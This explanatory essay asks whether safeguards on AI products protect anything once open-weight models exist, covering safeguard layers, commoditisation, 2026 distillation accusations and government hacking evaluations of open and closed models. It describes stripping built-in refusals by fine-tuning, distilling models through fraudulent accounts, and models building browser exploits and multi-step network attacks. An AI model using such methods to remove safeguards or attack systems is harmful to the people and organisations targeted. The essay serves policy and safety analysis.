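# Whether Safeguards on AI Products Protect Anything Once Base Model Weights Are Open

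## The argument that product safeguards protect nothing

Companies that sell access to AI products add safeguards against harmful use. The chatbot refuses some requests, a filter blocks others, and the company can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, alter and run on private machines, where no company filter or account rule applies. If one of these models can do the same work, a person refused by the product can use it instead, and the product's safeguards would seem to achieve nothing. Whether that is true depends partly on which safeguards remain in a downloaded model and partly on who bothers to download one.

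### From weights to a finished product

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them slightly whenever the model gets an example wrong. Once training ends, they determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it can use the model.

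The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, divides the making of an AI product into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material. They then train a model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, the general model from which finished models and products are made. It has learned a great deal, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or decline requests.

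Post-training covers all the training a developer adds after the base model, including training to refuse harmful requests. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than building a base model, and people other than the original developer can do it if they have the weights. In a related technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so copies much of its ability. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and distillation lets others build nearly as capable a system for much less.

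A trained model is only one part of an AI product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The operator, the company that runs the product, adds several layers around the weights. It writes standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and it adds filters, separate programs that check what the user types and what the model answers. It connects the model to tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. It also requires customers to open accounts, which it can limit or close, and monitors use for signs of abuse.

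The operator does not have to be the company that trained the model. An integrator is a company that builds a product on a model, its own or someone else's, such as a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI developer. An integrator that rents a model has the developer's protections as well as its own, while one that downloads a model has only the protections it builds and any that training left in the weights.

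Customers can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" because most developers keep back the training data and the training process. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Many users never handle the weights themselves and instead go to a host, a company that stores open-weight models for download or runs them for customers. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot call back the copies of an open one.

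### Where safeguards sit

Protections against misuse can sit in four places, and it helps to have a plain example of each.

| Place | Example | Who puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | The developer leaves virology papers out of the training text, so that the model never learns what is in them | The model's developer |
| The weights | Post-training teaches the model to refuse when someone asks how to build a bomb | The model's developer |
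| The operator's systems | A filter reads each answer and stops those that contain malicious code | The company that runs the product |
| The world outside | A firm that makes DNA to order checks each order for dangerous sequences | Firms and public bodies that may have nothing to do with AI |

Built-in safeguards are protections contained in the model's weights, either as knowledge missing because of choices about training data or as refusals learned in post-training. A durable safeguard is a built-in safeguard intended to withstand later changes to the weights. Product safeguards are protections that the operator runs around the model, such as filters, monitoring, account checks and limits on tools. The DNA firm's check belongs to neither group, and it works the same way whichever model the customer consulted, if any.

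Researchers more often sort safeguards by when they apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses five stages of a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Sorting safeguards by where they sit is more useful for the present question, because someone who downloads a model gets its weights but not the software on the operator's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, names four protections: alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), sandboxing (restricting what an AI system can touch), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only alignment is a property of the model itself, while the other three depend on software and staff that the company controls.

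### Four premises

The argument against product safeguards is short enough to set out in full.

1. An open-weight model can do what the product's model does.
2. Product safeguards do not come with the weights, and people who have the weights can remove the built-in safeguards cheaply.
3. People whom the product stops will switch to an open-weight model.
4. Stopping deliberate misuse is what product safeguards are for.

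Therefore product safeguards protect nothing.

The argument requires only that open-weight models be capable enough for the misuse in question. A fraudster who wants persuasive letters can use a model that writes them, even if it is poor at mathematics. Open-weight models tend to reach a given level of ability some time after closed ones, and this delay, the capability gap, is only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The gap matters only for misuse that requires an ability open models do not have yet.

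The premise about removal combines two claims. The first is that filters and account rules don't come with the downloaded weights, which is nearly true by definition because they run on the operator's machines. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially switch it off. The second is that built-in safeguards are easy to remove, which is an empirical claim about how well training holds up against more training. Tse and colleagues observe that one person's modified copy can circulate to a large number of users, so most of them need only find the copy and don't need any skill in fine-tuning.

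Few people dispute that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, but people disagree about whether this is a good thing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open weights and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters of open models see this loss of control as a strength, since no single company can then decide who uses a model or how.

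The argument depends on people actually switching to an open-weight model after a product refuses or bans them, not just on their being able to. They must know of an alternative, think it worth the trouble, and carry out the switch.

The premise about purpose is easy to overlook because it sounds like a truism. Without it, the other three premises support only the narrower conclusion that product safeguards fail to stop people who mean harm. The claim that safeguards protect nothing also requires that they have no other purpose.

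### How much blocked misuse a safeguard prevents

Stated as an all-or-nothing claim, the argument is hard to test against evidence. It becomes easier with a measure that can take values in between. The share of blocked misuse that a safeguard really prevents is

1 − w × q

where w is the share of blocked users who switch, and q is how well the open model serves them compared with the product. Both run from 0 to 1. If the open model would serve a user even better than the product, q simply counts as 1.

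The formula comes from splitting blocked users into two groups. Those who do not switch make up a share of 1 − w, and the safeguard prevents all of their misuse. Those who switch make up the share w and still get a fraction q of what they wanted, so the safeguard prevents 1 − q of their misuse. The total share of misuse prevented is (1 − w) + w × (1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − w × q.

Suppose a chat product blocks 1,000 people who want help writing fraudulent emails (these numbers are invented to show the arithmetic). If 300 of them switch to an open-weight model, w is 0.3, and if that model does the job 80% as well, q is 0.8. Then w × q is 0.24, so the safeguard prevents 76% of the misuse it blocked. If 900 switch to a model that is 90% as good, the safeguard still prevents 19%.

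The figure reaches zero only if w × q equals 1, and since neither number can exceed 1, both must equal 1. The full conclusion therefore requires every blocked user to switch and the open model to serve all of them as well as the product would have. All but one of the premises concern these two quantities. Ability and the ease of removing safeguards largely determine q, and people's behaviour determines w, although a model that is awkward to set up will lower both. The premise about purpose, which does not appear in the formula, is the assumption that the formula measures everything a product safeguard is worth.

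The formula counts only people whom the product has stopped, so it leaves out requests that slip past the filter. It also counts only moves to open-weight models. Someone who goes to a laxer closed product or back to a search engine may also do harm, but not because of open weights. The values w and q are averages. Someone trying to write a fraudulent email needs very different things from a model than someone trying to make a nerve agent, so each kind of misuse has its own w and q, and a single figure for all misuse would hide these differences.

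### The argument in print

The strongest published version of the argument is in Trent Kannegieter's *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (2025). Kannegieter, then a law student at Yale who had worked at AI start-ups, wrote it two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek shook stock markets with cheap models that rivalled far costlier American ones. The article is mostly about how commoditisation, the process by which competing products become interchangeable and buyers choose on price, would affect the AI industry, but it also discusses safety. Policy and product teams at the leading developers test their models by attacking them, and use public input to shape how the models behave. Kannegieter argues that this work is "only valuable if users run their models". Once people can get similar performance from models hosted in various jurisdictions, any one company's rules constrain them far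 less, and the teams that write those rules lose much of their influence.

Kannegieter's claim is weaker than the four premises. He writes "far less", not "nothing", and his claim is conditional, since he thought commoditisation had not yet arrived. In the formula's terms, he describes a world where w × q rises towards 1 as alternatives multiply. He adds that when only a few companies have capable models, a government or an industry body has few places to watch. Each new supplier is one more place where someone might obtain a model without safeguards, and one more party that any voluntary agreement has to include. He concludes that self-regulation by developers will not be enough and that states will have to act.

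OpenAI has written a similar idea into its own rules. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last in that form.

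Google goes further in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The company writes that its precautions would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also applies this point to release decisions, reasoning that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, the marginal risk of releasing its own is probably low. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This extends the argument about blocked users to a whole model, since harm that people could do anyway does not count against the new release. Bengio and colleagues see a problem with applying this reasoning one release at a time, because small additions can compound into a large increase in total risk even if each looked acceptable when the developer made it.

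## How base models become interchangeable, and who gains

Kannegieter's warning depended on AI models becoming commodities, which he thought had not yet happened in March 2025. Since then, open-weight models have improved quickly, and large American companies have built products on Chinese ones. But in the same period Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, became the world's most valuable start-up. Whether models are now commodities depends on how we define a commodity.

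### What makes a product a commodity

Commodities such as corn and crude oil are interchangeable within a grade, so a seller who charges more than the others loses the sale. Manufactured products rarely start out this way, but they can become interchangeable. Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied why successful companies fail, explained how in a March 2004 talk, reproduced in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). Companies usually improve their products faster than customers can make use of the improvements. Typists using early personal computers had to stop and let the chip catch up, but by 2004 chips were far faster than most office workers needed. Once a product is more than good enough, Christensen argued, customers stop paying extra for a better version, and the maker can no longer set its version apart from the others.

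An AI model is a commodity for a particular task if buyers can replace it with a rival's model at little cost and get results they consider just as good. It may be a commodity for one task but not for another. For example, ten models may summarise an email equally well while only two of them can repair a large piece of software without help.

A falling price does not always mean that a model has become a commodity. A company can cut its price because it has found a cheaper way to run its own model, even if nobody else can match that model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. By their scores, open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until December 2024.

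Openness does not make models interchangeable either. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but according to Cloutier and colleagues no one used it for economically valuable work. Free access to the weights also doesn't guarantee a low price for the service. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the business side of Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, complained in July 2026 that people label open and Chinese models as cheap. He said that a model as good as the best could be priced to match, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*.

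Joel Spolsky, a programmer who wrote about the software business, argued in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that a product is not truly a commodity until people can switch to a substitute without effort. He had moved hard drives from IBM computers to Dell computers, and the machines started up as before. Office software was different, because switching to even a free replacement for Microsoft Office took time and trouble. Spolsky himself kept using a browser he liked less, partly because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. AI models fall somewhere between hard drives and office software. Replacing one model with another is technically simple because both take in and return text, but a company that has fitted its instructions and tests to one model must redo part of that work for the next.

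### Who gains when one layer becomes cheap

Spolsky mainly wanted to explain why profit-seeking companies paid for free software. His answer uses the economic idea of complements, products that people buy together, such as petrol and cars. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. He concluded that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

The personal computer shows how this works. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published the details of how they connected, so that other companies could make memory cards and printers for it. These cheap complements helped IBM sell more PCs. But Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, had been careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence. It sold the same system to the hundreds of companies that copied IBM's machine. The computers became a commodity with thin profits, and all of them needed Microsoft's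 software, so PCs were now a cheap complement to Microsoft's product.

Christensen studied the same episode and asked where the profit went. In the early decades of computing, machines were not good enough for customers, and the most successful companies designed every part to work together. IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the industry's profit. Once computers were good enough, manufacturers could assemble them from standard parts and easily copy each other's improvements. The processor and operating system still limited the product, so the profit moved to Intel and Microsoft. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, opens with IBM's decision to buy both from suppliers, and describes it as consistent with the standard advice of the time, which was to outsource everything except a company's core business.

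He drew a general rule from such cases. When one layer of an industry becomes a commodity, the layer next to it stops being a commodity, because its makers can now adapt the cheap layer to their own needs. His example in 2004 was Linux, the free operating system. Google ran its search engine on Linux, which became an unseen part of the product. If AI models follow the same path, the gains should go to the companies that make finished products from them and to those that supply what every model needs. Kannegieter expected this, with value moving up to applications and down to chips and cloud computing.

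A weakness of the theory is that a product can stop being good enough when customers start to want more. In his 2004 talk, Christensen forecast that mobile phones would become standard assemblies of parts and that profit would leave the handset makers. Three years later Apple released the iPhone, whose hardware and software it designed together, and it became one of the most profitable products ever sold. Phones had been good enough for customers in 2004, but customers then wanted much more. Demand for what AI can do has also been rising very fast.

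### How rivals come to match each other

Competing laboratories discover much the same things. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of chatbots and agents into three phases: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. At the start of each phase, one company makes an advance, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. They find that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each phase as in the one before. The rivals that match each other are still few and well funded. Kannegieter pointed out that the often-cited figure of about $6 million for DeepSeek's training covered only the computing for one stage of it, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at many hundreds of millions.

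Some of the matching is also only apparent. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test, as Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge, so two models with equal scores may still differ in ordinary use.

Some companies give models away because they earn their money on something else, as in the argument Spolsky made two decades ago. Meta released the Llama models and earns its money from advertising. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and in July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Google and OpenAI signed along with dozens of others, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined. Cheap models increase demand for chips, so Nvidia's position fits Spolsky's argument, but it is harder to know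 whether that explains the decision. When Spolsky applied his argument to Netscape's release of its browser code, he conceded that the company's managers may simply not have known what they were doing.

Moonshot is an exception to the pattern. Huang Zhenxin said that its largest source of revenue is selling access to the same models whose weights it releases. Spolsky's warning about Sun Microsystems applies to companies in that position. He thought Sun was making both software and hardware cheap, which would leave it with nothing to sell at a premium. Moonshot has some protection for now because its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Huang said the company does not install it on customers' own machines because a model of that size is so hard to deploy.

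### The distillation accusations of 2026

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the most disputed way of catching up. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. In June it accused Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology group whose laboratory makes the Qwen models. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported on a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic counted over 28.8 million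 exchanges from nearly 25,000 fake accounts. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Published | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | up to February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | up to February 2026 |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | up to February 2026 |
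| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of Qwen, and calls this the largest such campaign it has measured. The rise between February and September may reflect more distillation, better detection, or both.

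The companies and the Chinese government have rejected the charge or not answered it. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called distillation common practice across the industry and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. China's commerce ministry has said claims of industrial-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts on them, according to *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* in the Russian outlet The Insider.

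Moonshot faced a more specific charge in July, when the White House accused it of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to make Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin denied it on 21 July and credited three techniques Moonshot had developed itself. He said one of them gets as much out of 20 trillion units of training text as other methods get out of 40 trillion. Two days later, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company saw no evidence for the American claim. Anthropic's September figures do not settle this dispute. They show heavy traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, but nearly all the requests in the episode it describes in most detail went to Opus, a different Claude model.

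The number of exchanges a company collected doesn't establish how much its model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses. But it reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought large gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than those companies collected. In the post Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but cannot make them equal.

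In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from Claude could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. The distilled model did not have Claude's safeguards. A closed developer's safeguards can therefore fail to cover its own model's abilities once those abilities are in someone else's weights.

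### Control passes to the integrator

American companies now build on these models. Cursor, a coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen. Axios describes open-weight models as cheaper and more flexible, and Amodei acknowledges that they give customers more control.

With open weights, the integrator decides what the product refuses, what it records, and whom it bans. The developer of a closed model can forbid certain uses and cut off a company that builds on it, but Moonshot has no such power over Cursor's users. A company that handles bookings and payments doesn't want its assistant helping fraudsters, but integrators may care much less about harms that don't affect their business.

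GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI), reportedly kept the base model of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and gained its extra ability from post-training alone. If so, the improvement came from a stage that is cheaper than training a base model, and that an integrator can carry out itself after downloading a model. Refusals also come from post-training, so whoever last trains the model for commercial reasons determines, deliberately or not, how much of its refusal behavior remains.

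Many companies won't run such a large model on their own machines and will rent it from a host. Hosts could impose their own rules, but those that run the same open-weight model offer largely interchangeable services. A host with strict filters might lose customers to one without them, so a rule that only one host adopts is unlikely to have much effect.

Users may not know whose rules apply. Anthropic claims that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If that is right, people who had chosen a Chinese model were using an American one, presumably with some of its safeguards, and neither they nor their employers had any way to tell.

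### What a company saves by switching

Companies pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Cloutier and colleagues describe capable open models as costing a fraction of what the closed leaders charge. To see when this is enough to make a buyer switch, consider a hypothetical firm that uses a model for 100,000 customer requests a month, at 20,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in total. Suppose the closed model costs $10 per million tokens and mishandles 5% of requests, while a hosted open-weight model costs $1 per million and mishandles 8%. An employee has to correct each mistake.

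| | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill for the model | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Mistakes to put right | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Total cost if each mistake costs $5 | $45,000 | $42,000 |
| Total cost if each mistake costs $50 | $270,000 | $402,000 |

Switching to the open model cuts the firm's model bill by 90%, but its total cost falls by only 7% when mistakes are cheap and rises by almost half when they are expensive. The open model saves $18,000 and causes 3,000 more mistakes, so the firm should switch only if a mistake costs less than $6. The discount is enough reason to switch for sorting customer emails, but it hardly matters for work where an engineer needs an hour to find each error.

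Firms also have to pay Spolsky's switching cost. If moving to the open model takes $60,000 of engineering work, the firm in the cheap case needs 20 months to recover that cost by saving $3,000 a month. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average in the current phase, or about a dozen in 20 months. The comparison would be out of date long before the firm recovered its money. A firm with a hundred times the traffic would recover the same cost in about a week, so large users have far more reason to switch than small ones.

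### Why the leaders are still earning

Companies that sell closed models were not struggling to charge for them in 2026, as they should have been if models had simply become commodities. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August at more than $65 billion a year, based on recent sales projected over twelve months. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI. Axios reported in July that business customers kept paying premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all still depended on selling access to closed models, though two of them had signed the letter in favour of open ones.

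These revenue figures show that many buyers see a difference worth paying for in closed models. They don't prove that closed models are a good business, because training new models is very expensive. An enormous amount of work also clearly runs on models that anyone can download. Fireworks, a host for open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March, though the dates are months apart and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT. This pattern fits a market that has split, with open models used heavily at low prices and closed models earning high revenue from fewer, more expensive tokens.

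Part of the premium may pay for ability that tests miss. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they preferred Fable for their daily work. They largely blame the tests, and Axios reported that Anthropic's models still topped most independent rankings. Cloutier and colleagues also credit the product around the model. Late in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on their tests, but people found Opus more useful because Anthropic had spent longer on the software that lets a model work through a long task, use tools and recover from errors. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, went on general release in May 2025, and by their account the company has earned nearly all of its revenue since then.

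Christensen's theory explains this fairly well. In 2025 and 2026, AI models were not yet good enough at long, independent work, and in such periods the advantage lies with companies that design all the parts together, as IBM did with its early computers. Anthropic makes both the model and the software around it. The theory also explains why model developers are moving into finished products. Anthropic has released ready-made tools for financial firms, and it is setting up a company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to provide AI services to businesses. Kannegieter saw the same move in OpenAI's plans early in 2025, and interpreted its data centres and its products for governments and schools as insurance in case its models stopped being special.

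So integrators and the developers of closed models are competing to sell the finished product, and the developers have not lost. This matters for safety because a developer that sells the product itself keeps its own safeguards in place for users.

### Which part of the market is a commodity

By late 2026, several models did everyday work well enough to be interchangeable. This work included answering routine questions, summarising, translating, drafting ordinary text, and a growing share of standard programming. Buyers could choose among suppliers on price for these tasks, and the base model had become a replaceable component. Most of what a fraudster or spammer needs is work of this kind, so the open model is likely to serve them nearly as well as the product, and q in the formula is close to 1.

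Long and difficult tasks, where mistakes are serious and the software around the model matters as much as the weights, had not become a commodity. Customers still paid several times more for the leading closed products and faced real switching costs. But writing short programs was a frontier ability in 2023, and three years later many downloadable models could do it. An ability that only closed models have can therefore be expected to become a commodity, and the value of a safeguard on it depends on how long that takes.

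## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

Open-weight models already match closed ones at everyday work, so the first premise of the argument depends on how long they take to catch up on the hardest tasks. Published estimates of that delay range from about two to ten months. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from which tests researchers choose and how they measure the delay.

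### Counting the delay

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a scale of ability, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days, using an index meant for comparing models over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The older Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 175 days.

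The gap then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models and was 93 days behind. The method also works only for levels that an open model has already reached. No open-weight model had matched Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the same index, so that delay was not yet known.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, it had put the average at three months and 7 points. The overall gap therefore did not shrink, which is hard to reconcile with Cloutier and colleagues' finding that open models caught up twice as fast in each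 new phase. However, they timed how long rivals took to match particular advances, while Epoch AI measured the overall gap.

The gap measured for any single model is quite uncertain. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.60, with a margin of error from 148.44 to 159.28. The bottom of that range is below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and the top is above the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. The result is compatible with a gap of about eight months or with no gap, so averages over several models are more reliable.

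### Why the answer depends on the test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and three American closed models through the same tests. One of the three, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to selected partners. The scores are percentages from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

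| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing real software (public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

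The mathematics questions were too easy to separate the four models, which all got nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 below on the private one. CAISI wrote the private test and never published it, so developers couldn't train for it. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

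*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Most headline estimates of the gap rely at least partly on public tests, so they probably understate it somewhat.

The gap also depends on the kind of ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months, but level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a gap of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

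A delay in months shows how much less an open model can do only if one also knows how fast the frontier is moving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covered a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus measured the length of task, in expert working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. If the best closed models managed three-hour tasks, open ones would manage tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later, at the same pace and with the same delay, the figures would be about twelve hours and six.

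### Hacking, the best-measured danger

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, which each model attempted five times. The tasks ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to eight that normally need a specialist with ten or more years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

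AISI also built simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. The one it reported in detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

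AISI combined the two kinds of test to estimate an overall lag of four to seven months. The open-weight models it tested internally in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or just lose track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders responding to the attack.

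Later that month AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a public test made at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the browser do what an attacker wants.

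| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The evaluators had switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. This is the right comparison for q, which compares the open model with the product as it would be without the block.

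The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 has strong general scores but is weak at hacking. If Moonshot trained it on answers copied from Claude, those answers would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. A product safeguard would then have kept an ability out of an open-weight model and lengthened its lag behind closed ones. But this is a guess. Moonshot denies the copying, and in Anthropic's experiments a distilled model gained hacking ability even when the copied material contained little about hacking.

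GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published tests of it in September. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this evidence the gap was about four months.

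Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench is 14%, while the leading American models averaged 49% on the same benchmark in the joint test. The joint average may have included different models, and the set-ups differed. Percentages from two laboratories should not be mixed, even when the test has the same name.

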